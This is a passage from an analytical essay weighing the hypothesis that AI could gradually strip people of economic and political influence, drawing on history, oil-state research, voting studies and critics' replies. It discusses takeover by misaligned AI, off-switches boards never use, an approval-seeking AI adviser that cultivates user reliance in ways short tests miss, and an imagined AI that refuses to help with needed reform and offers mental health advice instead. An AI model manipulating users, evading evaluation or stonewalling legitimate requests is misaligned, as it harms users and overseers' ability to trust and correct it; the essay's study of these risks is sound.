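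The model supports only the economic part of the argument, by showing how people could become unnecessary as workers. Korinek and Suh chose the numbers for illustration, and they assume a single household that supplies all the labour and owns all the machines, so it is richer than ever when its wages collapse. The model does not show who would own the machines or who would govern.

### What if people own the machines?

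If people own the AI systems, people receive the profits and could then have more influence than before. Duvenaud thinks such ownership would be fragile. He compares the owners to English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who had land and political connections but mostly failed to share in the new industrial wealth.

The history is more mixed than that. Landowners with coal under their fields or London streets on their estates did very well, and the landed class began its steep decline only with the farming depression of the 1870s. Still, over a century or so the aristocracy lost most of its hold on government without a revolution, while many of its members stayed rich. This is a good example of relative disempowerment but a poor one of absolute disempowerment, and Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't live off a small share of a machine economy for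 ever.

Duvenaud expects the serious danger to come later, when the economy has doubled so many times that something basic like land or energy runs short. Korinek and Suh's work gives this some support. When they add a resource in fixed supply, automation eventually outpaces investment even if some tasks are always left for people. In their otherwise benign first scenario, even a resource that takes only a tenth of all income makes wages peak after about 10 years and ends the scarcity of labour after 25.

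### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people who lose influence over the economy could protect themselves through the state, or through a culture that values human work, because losing influence in one system weakens their influence in the others. Suppose a parliament considers a law requiring hospitals to employ human doctors. Hospital companies that have already automated have a strong interest in stopping it and plenty of money for lobbying and advertising. If the law doesn't pass, more income shifts from wages to profits. The government then depends more on taxing those companies, and the next such law is harder to pass.

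Governments could also gain a reason to shut citizens out of politics. Duvenaud imagines people whose only income is a state payment and who can get ahead only by campaigning for a bigger one. Many would become more or less full-time activists. A government that found this pressure unmanageable might limit participation, and doing so would no longer weaken the economy.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture at the start of this process because people's values guide how they vote and regulate. It treats social media's effects on elections and public trust as proof that the process is already under way, but it cites only one work, from 2014, for this sweeping claim. Duvenaud suggests, more tentatively, that machines that mostly talk to one another could develop their own norms, and he points to the fights over how chatbots present controversial topics.

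Spillover can also work in people's favour. Voters who still control their government can tax AI companies, and the money can keep households influential as customers. Spillover works mainly against people only if the side that automates gains resources faster than the side that resists. That is plausible if labour's share of income falls as in the table above, but it isn't inevitable. Duvenaud says that AI would strengthen harmful incentives but also help people see what was happening and act together, and that it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

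### Do institutions respond to people because they need them?

The historical case comes largely from the sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly described how European kings needed money and soldiers for their wars. Their subjects resisted, and after bargaining, rulers conceded rights and a role for parliaments in return for taxes and recruits. When armies grew to include much of the male population, governments had to offer ordinary people more. In an earlier essay, Tilly noted that many newly independent states of the twentieth century, by contrast, got their weapons and training from foreign powers. Their armies never had to bargain with the population in the same way, so civilians had little power over them.

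But need did not always lead to bargaining. Russia's rulers needed men and money as much as other rulers did, and got them by tying peasants to the land. Tilly found more bargaining where wealth came from trade, and merchants could hide that wealth or move it elsewhere. Bargaining seems to have depended on whether people could withhold what their rulers wanted.

States funded by oil offer a more modern test, because they can operate without taxing their citizens much. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for differences such as income. Low taxes and generous spending seemed to make citizens demand less say in government, and oil money also paid for police and soldiers.

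Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Because oil states differed from other countries in many ways long before they had oil, Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and if anything became less so. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies took most of the profits until governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s, so earlier decades can't show what oil money does to a government. They found that in later decades oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies.

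That is a good reply, and it fits the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues propose. It also limits the finding to a few decades and to countries that were not already democratic. Norway, where everyone could vote by 1913, discovered its big oil fields in 1969 and remained a democracy. Its parliament puts most of the oil money in a savings fund and limits how much the government may spend. A defender of the hypothesis can correctly point out that Norway's government has never stopped needing its people, because they still do most of the country's work and pay heavy taxes, but the same can be said of almost any potential counterexample.

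*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares governments that would depend on taxes from AI to oil states. In the Gulf monarchies, people lose out on political influence but live fairly well, so these states support a prediction of relative disempowerment much better than one of absolute disempowerment. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman, for example, provide their citizens with free schooling, health care and many public jobs. The paper is wrong about these two countries when it asserts that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

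Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are a counterexample to this view. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work yet have almost no political rights, while the state looks after a small group of citizens whose labour it needs much less.

Slavery is a harsher example. In 1860 about four million people were enslaved in the United States, and the cotton economy could not run without them. Their lives were terrible even though they were needed, contrary to what Duvenaud's remark suggests. Duvenaud gives North Korea as an example of a population without influence, but its government needs workers and soldiers too. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* otherwise endorses the argument but concedes that many regimes have needed their people and treated them badly.

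The best reply is that people gain power from being needed only when they can refuse to work. The American Civil War gave enslaved workers a chance to do so. W. E. B. Du Bois, in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), called their flight from the plantations to the Union armies a general strike. It deprived the South of labour and gave the North workers and soldiers, and military service became a strong argument for citizenship. On this reading, slavery shows that being needed is not enough to give people power, which is consistent with the hypothesis that people can't keep power once nobody needs them.

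Pensioners are a better test of that, since most no longer work or fight. Governments in rich democracies still treat them generously, largely because they vote. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* makes a similar point by citing Mitt Romney's remark about the 47% of Americans who pay no income tax. These people can still vote, so the link between taxation and representation may be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. The essay treats people's ability to rebel or stop working as more important.

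Pensioners, however, have allies who work. Their children would rather not support them alone, workers expect to be old one day, and the officials who count pensioners' votes and pay their pensions have elderly parents too. If nobody's work were needed, nobody could lend influence to anyone else in this way. History has many examples of a working majority protecting dependent groups but none of a whole population that had become dependent, which seems to me the most important gap in the evidence.

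In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen replies that a single person already has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, yet societies hardly ever unite to exploit individuals. He argues that AI systems in different countries and companies would also be unlikely to unite against people, so checks and balances should continue. But rivalry protects people mainly because the rivals want something from them. A worker with a bad boss can move to another company only if one wants to hire them. Similarly, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* notes that checks and balances among humans do not keep monkeys alive.

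### Why the loss might be permanent, and what would count against the argument

Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of influence to be permanent because people would also lose the means to regain it. Someone who loses all their savings today can rebuild them by working. If their work were worth nothing, they would have no way to earn more once everything they owned was gone.

The same applies to force. Duvenaud points out that someone who announces a coup on the radio today still has to convince a great many soldiers, and that anyone who doubts the announcement can phone a few of them and ask. If the army consists of robots, whoever has administrator access controls it, and unarmed people can't do much about that. Governments may also refuse to let citizens have AI systems that are good at organising protests, which would weaken the most obvious remedy, asking AI for help. (*Thoughts on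 Gradual Disempowerment*, though it agrees that states would lose their reason to serve citizens, expects power to pass to a small number of people and not away from humans altogether.)

Permanent disempowerment is not certain. Duvenaud expects AI to make it much easier for large groups to reach and enforce agreements. People might therefore secure a lasting settlement while they still have enough influence to insist on one, but they could lose that influence first. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* adds that the point of no return could come years before any obvious harm and may not be sharply defined.

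This makes the hypothesis hard to test. Prosperity would not count against it, since Duvenaud predicts a long and comfortable period of cheap goods and better services before anything goes badly wrong. Another case like Norway would not count against it either, because the state there still needs its people. The best test would be a place where AI does most of the work and AI companies pay most of the taxes. If voters there kept winning, through several changes of government, policies that those companies opposed, that would be strong evidence against the central premise.

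Smaller tests could come sooner, and the indicators of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues propose might help with them. A government agency or an industry might hand a set of decisions to AI, regret it, and accept some loss to put people back in charge. If organisations did this regularly and survived against competitors that had not, it would be strong evidence that delegation can be reversed. Repeated attempts that ended in losing to those competitors would fit the pattern Kulveit and colleagues predict.

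## The view that AI continues an older loss of control

Kulveit and colleagues assume that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well so far. Some critics accept most of the argument but reject that assumption, and think AI is speeding up a loss of control that was already under way. In an online discussion of the paper, one wrote that people had long been losing power to bureaucracies and corporations, and had grown richer even though these systems were poorly aligned with their interests. A government that pursues economic growth without regard to how the gains are shared may do little harm at first, but the gap between growth and the public interest widens as inequality becomes extreme.

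*Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, written about a year later by one of the paper's co-authors, partly agrees. It acknowledges that the process may already be happening through advertising, corporate media and money in politics, which makes it unclear how far back it goes. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that existing models treat weak institutions and poor public reasoning as results of depending on AI, although institutions and public reasoning were declining before that dependence began. If so, people have less time to respond than the models suggest, and must rely on weaker governments to do so.

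### Machines made of people

Thomas Hobbes compared the state to an automaton, an "artificial man", in the introduction to *Leviathan* (1651). Leggett takes the comparison literally in *Feeding the Beast* (2021). A computer is anything that turns inputs into outputs by following rules, whatever it is made of. Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for the Analytical Engine, for example, used gears. Leggett argues that markets and other social structures can compute in the same sense, and that the dangerous superintelligent machine that philosophers warn about may already exist as corporate capitalism. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made a similar point in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), writing that when an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, "it matters little that their raw material is flesh and blood".

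Suppose an airline passenger asks for a refund that everyone at the company would consider fair, but the customer service agent's script doesn't allow it. The agent's supervisor has to keep refunds below a target, which comes from a budget the directors approved to satisfy shareholders. Most of those shareholders own the airline through a pension fund and will never hear of the case. Any of these people could make an exception once, but the company would replace an employee who did so every day. So the airline would keep protecting its profits even if its whole staff changed and none of them cared much about profits.

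Leggett's definition is too broad to support the conclusion by itself, since it also covers a chess club, which follows rules but is harmless. Companies also don't pursue a single goal as strictly as the comparison implies. Managers spend money on things that don't help shareholders, and a parliament can change directors' legal duties. Still, the airline example describes a real loss for the passenger, who would once have dealt with someone who had the authority to grant a request.

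According to *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, such arrangements spread because scripts and standard procedures are cheap, easy to copy and reliable. They have these advantages largely because they leave employees little to decide. Information technology also makes more of life measurable, so organisations can manage it through targets that miss part of what matters. The co-author notes that this can happen "even with stupid AI", and was already worried about it before learning about deep learning in 2012.

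Other writers see AI as a product of corporate power as well as a tool for it. Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, argues that the pursuit of general AI helps establish the business corporation as the main authority in society. Lohmann (2020), in *Interpretation Machines*, traces political continuities between nineteenth-century and twenty-first-century automation. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* argues that executives who keep the right to switch off their AI systems may never use it, because people often absorb the reasoning of the company, government or ideology around them and in effect become its "tools". The post adds that simpler algorithms already have this effect on a smaller scale.

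### Tools that turn money into influence

In the comments under that post, the participant who had asked whether a majority could get a data centre switched off argued that companies already ignore laws and a few people already hold most of the power, and that AI has had little to do with this so far. A second participant disagreed that AI had played little part in the last couple of years. The second also thought the claim was wrong about earlier periods if AI counts as one of the "information processing and person modelling technologies that help turn money into influence", and gave algorithmic trading and marketing as older examples. The first replied that such a trend was at most a couple of decades old and had held only in narrow circumstances in the West, and the second roughly agreed.

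They may have conceded too much, because clients were already paying for computer models of people in 1960 in order to win influence. That year, a company called Simulmatics used old opinion polls to sort American voters into 480 types, such as Catholic women in eastern cities who usually voted Democratic. A computer then estimated how each type would react if the presidential campaign turned to a given issue, and the company sold its reports to John F. Kennedy's side. Nobody has shown that the reports changed the election, and the effects of many later products of this kind are also in doubt, so it is hard to say when this way of seeking influence began to work.

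AI has made some political manipulation cheaper. In January 2024, an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls from an imitation of President Biden's voice telling them to save their vote for November. The man who made the recording told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. Biden still won the primary easily, and the Federal Communications Commission later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

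Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* that the main danger is the ordinary political and financial power of AI companies, and they worry that the fight over data centres distracts people from it. They also point out that data centres, unlike other big industrial sites, create very few jobs. This fits the rival view better. The owners of a steelworks needed the town's workers, which gave the town some leverage over them. A town can refuse planning permission for a data centre, but once it is built the town has much less to withhold.

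### How AI could weaken institutions while people keep their jobs

*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that citizens could lose some of their ability to agree on what they want and get it through accountable institutions, even if every AI system does what its user wants and has decent values. The paper also assumes that people still do much of the work. If it is right, people could lose influence while AI merely helps them with their work and institutions still need them.

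They describe government as a loop. Citizens vote, comment, complain and sue. Officials process this input by fixed procedures, then publish decisions that citizens can contest. The loop depends on this input taking effort. Writing a comment on a proposed regulation takes an evening, so officials receive roughly as many as they can read.

If an agency has ten officials who each read 50 comments a day, together they can read 10,000 in 20 working days. One person with an AI system can now send 100,000 comments, all different and plausible. The agency can make commenting harder, which keeps out some real citizens, or it can stop reading comments carefully. It can also have AI sort them, but then whoever designs the sorting influences whose comments officials read. Each campaigner gains by sending more, even though all of them would be better off if everyone sent less.

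Public agencies were flooded with mass submissions before anyone had a capable language model. When the US Federal Communications Commission reconsidered its rules on internet providers in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of them, and a 19-year-old student had sent 7.7 million using invented names. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how, after the 2020 election, activists sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to take staff away from running elections. These efforts needed only cheap software and angry volunteers. With AI, the comments no longer repeat one another, so officials can't pick out the fakes by looking for copied text.

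A second worry concerns shared errors. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority can be much more reliable than its members if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose 101 voters each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. The chance that the majority is right is

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{101-k} \approx 0.98$$

If all 101 voters ask the same chatbot and accept its answer, and the chatbot is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that voters were never fully independent, because they read the same newspapers. But rival newspapers can expose a false story in public, whereas conversations with a chatbot are private and continue throughout the day.

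Some evidence supports these mechanisms, but nobody has yet measured how much they have reduced citizens' influence. The two views are compatible, because people could lose influence over government while they still have jobs, and lose more if they lose those jobs.

### How much influence did citizens have before AI?

The best-known estimate comes from the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) they used 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about whether Americans favoured a particular change in national policy. They estimated how much support each change had among people with middling incomes, and among people at the 90th percentile, who are richer than nine in ten Americans. They recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups were for or against it. Then they checked whether the government had made the change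 within four years, and fitted the equation

$$P(\text{change adopted}) = a + b_1 M + b_2 R + b_3 G$$

where $M$ is support among middle-income people, $R$ is support among the affluent and $G$ is the balance of interest groups, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates were:

| Whose support | Effect when considered alone | Effect with the other two held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income people ($b_1$) | 0.64 | 0.03 |
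| Affluent people ($b_2$) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups ($b_3$) | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Policy follows middle-income opinion when that opinion is considered alone, but most of the relationship disappears after controlling for the views of the affluent, who usually want the same things. When the views of the affluent and of interest groups are held constant, the proposal most popular with middle-income people is only about 3 percentage points more likely to be adopted than the least popular one. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy.

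Critics soon found weaknesses. The two income groups' opinions were so closely correlated (about 0.78) that it is hard to tell which group the government was following. Omar Bashir tested the method on simulated data in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) and found that it tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people by a wide margin. The equation also explains only about 7% of the variation in what the government did.

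Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of the middle and the affluent were on opposite sides in only 185 of the 1,779 cases. The affluent got their way in 53% of these and the middle in 47%, a gap too small to suggest oligarchy. But the two groups were only about 11 percentage points apart on average in those cases, so a count of wins is weak evidence of what happens when they disagree strongly. Gilens had looked at larger disagreements in *Affluence and Influence* (2012) and found that on questions where the groups differed by at least 10 points, policy followed the affluent and showed almost no relationship with what the middle wanted.

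Peter Enns made a different objection in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015). Affluent and middle-income people tend to rank policies in much the same order, even when their levels of support differ. A government that listened only to the affluent would therefore still do much of what middle-income people wanted.

The figure of 0.03 is probably too low, but the finding that policy leans towards the affluent is better supported. *Not Just Money* (2021), by Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer, found a similar tilt in Germany, where private money matters much less in campaigns, so donations can't be the whole explanation.

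This evidence only partly supports the continuation view. The study treats 1981 to 2002 as a single period, so it can't show that citizens' influence was falling. It also concerns most Americans rather than humanity as a whole, since the affluent people and lobbyists who had more influence were also human. If Enns is right, middle-income Americans were protected mostly because their wishes overlapped with those of richer people. Automation might end that overlap. An affluent employer today has reasons to want good schools and hospitals for the company's workers, and would have fewer if machines did the work. A low estimate of voters' power can therefore make Kulveit and colleagues' warning more serious, because it suggests that voting was never the main safeguard.

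### What older institutions still needed from people

In the discussion of the original paper, the critic argued that corporations are limited because they can do only what they can persuade people to do, their directors are human, and employees can report wrongdoing or refuse to take part in lawbreaking that is too blatant. A co-author replied that the paper makes the same point about bureaucracies, which can do only what people can think of and human staff will carry out. The two agreed about these limits and disagreed mainly about whether institutions that had so often failed people should be called aligned.

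A tobacco case shows the limits of the continuation view. In the late 1980s a paralegal named Merrell Williams got a job sorting the internal files of the cigarette company Brown & Williamson for its lawyers. He secretly copied about 4,000 pages, which became public in 1994. They included a 1963 memo in which the company's top lawyer called nicotine addictive, something the industry had long denied. The papers helped American states win very large settlements. The company had great political influence and had misled the public for decades, which fits the continuation view. But it had to let a low-paid stranger read its secret files in order to sort them, whereas an AI system could now do that work without any clerk seeing the files.

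The same trend can have more than one cause. Corporations and bureaucracies weakened people's explicit influence, for example by lobbying against what voters wanted, but they still depended on employees. AI may remove that dependence. A graph of declining influence could look smooth even as this second cause replaced the first.

The second cause also predates AI. From 2016 Australia's government used a simple program, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for six months with no income would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those on benefits. Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year themselves. The automated system sent about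 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing.

Staff who objected could do little because they no longer handled most cases. The government wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Legal aid lawyers brought test cases, the government conceded in 2019 that debts based only on averaging were unlawful, and it later repaid the money. The episode supports both views. Ordinary software was enough to remove the officials' judgement, so the process is older than today's AI, but the remedy came from lawyers and judges whose work had not been automated.

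### Movement in the other direction

The continuation view is weakest if it means that people have steadily lost control since corporations and bureaucracies appeared, because they have also gained control in some ways. About one adult in eight could read in 1820, and nearly seven in eight can today. After the Reform Act of 1832, roughly one man in five and no women could vote in England and Wales. By 1928, nearly all adults could. Consumers also gained control, though less evenly. For example, until 1968 Americans needed AT&T's permission to attach another company's equipment to the telephone network.

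These gains came while companies and governments were growing much larger, and some of them changed what governments did. In Mississippi, about 7% of eligible Black residents were registered to vote before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and about 60% were two years later. Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington compared southern counties in *Valuing the Vote* (2014) and found that where the law abolished literacy tests for voters, state funding shifted towards counties with more Black residents. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary votes never matter.

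Machines have sometimes given people more political influence. Brazil's paper ballots were so complicated that many people with little schooling cast invalid votes by mistake. In 1996 the country began to replace them with electronic voting machines that displayed candidates' photographs. In the 1998 election most states used the machines only in municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. Thomas Fujiwara used that cut-off in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015) and found that the machines reduced blank and invalid votes by more than ten percentage points. States then spent more on health care, and fewer mothers with little education had underweight babies.

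A defender of continuity can reply that the gains came mostly before about 1970, and that union membership and trust in government have since fallen in the United States. This more modest claim covers only a few decades in some rich countries, and is much like the one the two forum participants settled on. It is also compatible with people reversing the trend, as they did before.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, asks whether losing relative power is necessarily bad. Groups often lose it as economies grow, and few people regret that industrialisation weakened the aristocracy. But the aristocrats' power went to other people, who used it to get things like schools and the vote. The precedent is much less reassuring if the power goes to AI systems, or to the few people who own them.

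### How to tell a faster trend from a new process

Both views imply that ordinary people will lose influence over companies and governments, but they lead to different predictions. If AI only speeds up the old process, the losses should be greatest where wealth and market power are most concentrated, whether or not machines do the work. Competition law, court challenges and limits on donations should also help about as much as they did before. If the new process is the main cause, the losses should grow with the share of work that people no longer do, even where ownership stays widely spread.

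A town that owns its electricity company would make a good test of this view. Suppose the company automates nearly every job, while residents keep their votes and equal shares. If they can still get prices and policies changed as easily as residents of a similar town whose company has a human workforce, concentrated ownership was probably the main problem all along. If managers increasingly ignore them even though nobody has bought them out, that suggests the problem is the loss of workers who could refuse orders or leak information. Researchers would need to follow many towns before and after automation, since those that automate early may already differ in other ways.

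Another test is which remedies stop working first. Strikes, leaks and refusals to carry out orders all depend on institutions needing staff, while votes and lawsuits depend on it less directly. If AI has started a new process, strikes, leaks and refusals should fail early, while elections still look healthy. If all these remedies weaken together, and began to do so before much automation, the older explanation is better. As with wages in Korinek and Suh's model, we can learn little from the absence of any break so far.

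## The view that disempowerment is not a separate risk

Several critics accept that institutions may stop needing people but deny that this adds a new danger beyond those AI researchers already worry about. Some think people would keep control as long as AI systems do what people want. Others expect most people to lose influence, but would blame misaligned AI or a small group that takes power. Still others doubt that losing control would be bad. It matters which of these points a critic is making, because putting a danger under a different name doesn't make it less likely.

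### Misaligned AI or rule by a few

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that its author calls very rough, makes the first two points in most detail. The author knows of no version of the hypothesis that leaves every human powerless without misaligned AI and is about as plausible as an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup. The author guesses, without a calculation, that if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of all humans is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

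The objection amounts to sorting possible futures by whether AI systems do what their owners want and by how many hands hold power:

| | Power is concentrated | Power is spread out |
|---|---|---|
| AI is aligned | A few people control everyone else through obedient AI | Rival companies and states compete, each with obedient AI |
| AI is misaligned | One AI system, or several acting together, takes over | Many AI systems each serve people a little badly, and the losses add up |

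Takeover by a misaligned AI is the standard scenario, but rule by a few people is also a familiar worry, and better alignment could make it worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that people who controlled an AI system powerful enough to dominate humanity could do so however they liked, and that plausibly nobody can be trusted with that much power. Such rule need not be permanent, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment from concentrated power still has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail.

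The critic takes the case of many slightly misaligned systems more seriously. The notes describe a scenario in which about 20 companies develop advanced AI and hundreds more sell products based on it. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. To keep up, people have to use AI that gives them a tiny part of the value it creates and diverts the rest to worthless ends. Those who warn about this look like political opponents attacking everyone else's way of life. The critic found this scenario more convincing than expected, but doubts that slight misalignment would persist. Companies could assign millions of AI researchers to the problem, and these researchers would be either aligned enough to solve it or so misaligned that the danger would be the familiar risk from misaligned AI. Alignment might nonetheless remain hard as AI systems take on more complex work,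 according to the notes.

Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Replying under the notes, Jan Kulveit wrote that if it means that AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, people could still lose their influence. If it means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he agrees that disempowerment would require misalignment, but then this is true almost by definition. The two also disagree about likelihood, since the critic replied that even the weaker kind of alignment would make gradual disempowerment much less worrying than AI that seeks power.

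The claim that the hypothesis reduces to concentrated power is mostly about classification. The critic finds the hypothesis much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power while those who own and control AI keep theirs, without anyone planning a coup. To a nurse who no longer has any say in how her country is run, it makes little difference whether fifty executives still do. The forum post *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* lists gradual disempowerment as one possible route to such a world, alongside deliberate power grabs and the "intelligence curse", in which governments and companies stop investing in people because AI does the work. Its author would like to know which route matters most. The answer would affect what to do, since rules against secret loyalties in military AI could stop a coup but wouldn't stop companies from legally replacing their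 staff.

### Could the people at the top lose control too?

The remaining case is one in which AI is aligned and power is spread out. The critic asks how presidents and the heads of AI companies could lose control in that situation, since they are few, want to stay in charge, and would have AI systems that obey them.

Kulveit answered that someone can keep formal power after losing real power. Officials have collected customs duties in the English monarch's name since the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money. Today's king has almost no say, though the tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kulveit expects government AI to serve the state as an institution rather than its current leader, because AI that served a president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and both officials and citizens would resist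 that. The critic wondered why leaders wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals.

Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power gently. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and James II lost his throne in 1688, which looks more like a violent takeover. That is right about the seventeenth century, but the later stages were quieter. In 1708, Queen Anne became the last monarch to refuse a bill that Parliament had passed, though no law has abolished the royal veto since. The example shows that a veto can remain in law long after it stops mattering, but not how all humans could lose control, because the monarchs' power went to ministers and members of parliament.

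### Would honest advisers give enough warning?

If AI systems are truthful, leaders can ask them whether a plan will make people lose control. The critic thinks leaders would want honest answers, and that AI could then help them reach an agreement, which should be easier with only a few countries and companies involved. In another discussion of the paper, a sceptic added that leaders would only have to ask for advice before handing an organisation over to AI, and wouldn't have to let humans make every decision.

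One reply under the notes was that political leaders already choose bad advisers when better ones are available. Kulveit imagined a different failure, in which an honest AI system confirms that disempowerment is happening and that only a massive reform of government would stop it. The system then declines to help, because destabilising the government is illegal and government-approved systems are watching it, and politely offers mental health advice instead.

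A further difficulty is that advice can itself reduce a person's control. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI system that can only talk. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the share of a person's behaviour that follows its advice after $t$ exchanges. Then

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

where $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades and $\eta$ is how strongly the latest message encourages it. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts by following 10% of the advice, with $\delta = 0.02$ and $\eta = 0.1$. After ten exchanges they follow about 63%.

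An adviser whose reward is the user's approval can answer questions well now, or cultivate a reliance that will increase its reward later. Cultivating reliance is the better strategy only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, the adviser's best strategy is never to cultivate reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but to do so in sessions of 16. A company that tests an adviser only in short conversations could therefore miss the problem. Erasing the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, but it doesn't undo the effects of advice the person has already followed.

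This is a mathematical result about an adviser whose goal is approval, so the critic could fairly call it another case of misalignment. The people in the model can only follow the advice or do what they would have done anyway. They can't use it to make a new plan, as a leader would after an honest warning. Oberman gives a good reason not to assume that people's freedom to ignore an adviser makes it safe, but does not refute the case for truthful advisers.

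### A veto that costs too much to use

A reader of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argued that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off, would solve the problem. The forum post about executives who never use their off-switches starts from a similar assumption, that engineers know how to build powerful AI that shuts down on request. Its author then looks for ways people could still permanently lose their influence. For example, competitors might drive out any organisation that ever used its veto.

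Imagine two freight companies run entirely by AI. Each board can halt its system for a while to make it treat the towns along its routes better. The scores below, which are invented, combine a company's yearly profit with the value its board places on being in control:

| | The other company halts | The other company carries on |
|---|---|---|
| This company halts | 8 | 2 |
| This company carries on | 12 | 5 |

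Each board scores higher by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both carry on and get 5, although each would get 8 if both halted. Every off-switch works, and an honest AI adviser would correctly tell each board not to halt alone.

The critic replies that the same leaders would face each other again and again, so they could punish anyone who broke an agreement. Suppose that a cheat gets 12 this year and 5 every year afterwards, and that a board values next year's result at a fraction $d$ of this year's. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if

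$$\frac{8}{1-d} \geq 12 + \frac{5d}{1-d}, \quad \text{that is, if } d \geq \tfrac{4}{7}$$

Most boards are at least that patient, so an agreement could hold. It would break down if halting alone for one year were enough to bankrupt a company, because no rival would be left to punish the company that cheated. But the surviving company's board would then have no rival to fear and could use its veto freely, so power would be concentrated, as the critic predicts. For everyone to remain powerless, competition would have to stay close for a very long time and every attempt at an agreement would have to fail. This could happen between great powers that can't inspect each other's AI systems, but the two conditions are hard to meet together. In the forum post, the loss doesn't count as permanent while people might still agree to shut the systems down.

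The sceptic in the other discussion doubted that owners would need to halt anything. A defender of the hypothesis had predicted that a team telling its AI to gain as much power as possible would beat a team that also required humans to stay in charge. The sceptic answered that aligned AI could compete just as hard for the second team and let its owners decide later how to use the power it gained. Keeping everyone alive in the meantime would be cheap, since feeding humanity costs only about 1% of world output by the sceptic's estimate.

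This reply is strong on the winnings but weaker on how organisations behave while they compete. If AI-run companies win by polluting rivers or swaying elections, owners who wait until the end to take charge may be unable to undo the damage. The defender also pointed out that confirming an AI system is trustworthy could be expensive even when it is, which would give an advantage to companies that don't check. Unlike the dispute over labels, this argument bears directly on how likely disempowerment is, and it depends on how expensive control is and how long it stays that way.

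### More power for individuals

In a post on Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen asks "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" and suggests in the title that AI might bring gradual empowerment. He expects many people to own AI, because others were already copying the Chinese company DeepSeek's models very cheaply. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. In one of the cheapest projects of early 2025, a Berkeley team spent about $30 applying DeepSeek's training method to a number game, starting with a small model that another company had already built and given away. Still, free models let far more people use AI than could afford to develop it.

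Cowen doesn't say what individuals would gain, but legal help is one example. In American eviction cases, landlords usually have a lawyer and tenants rarely do. If both sides get a good AI lawyer, the tenant gains more, because the landlord already had legal help. AI can therefore make power more equal, even in a contest that one side must lose. People can also gain without anyone else losing, for example by being able to understand a medical report or write to an official in a foreign language.

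These gains are compatible with the hypothesis, because a tenant can become better at using the law while tenants as a group lose influence over its content. Cowen's test considers a single person facing a united society, so it can't detect that kind of loss. A worker striking alone has almost no bargaining power today and would have almost none in an automated economy, so the test would show no change even if collective strikes no longer had any effect.

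If Cowen is right that AI systems won't unite against people, a joint attack on humanity is less likely. But Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence through competition, which can happen without collusion. Widespread ownership, another part of Cowen's argument, would make disempowerment less likely, provided the owners can influence what their AI systems do.

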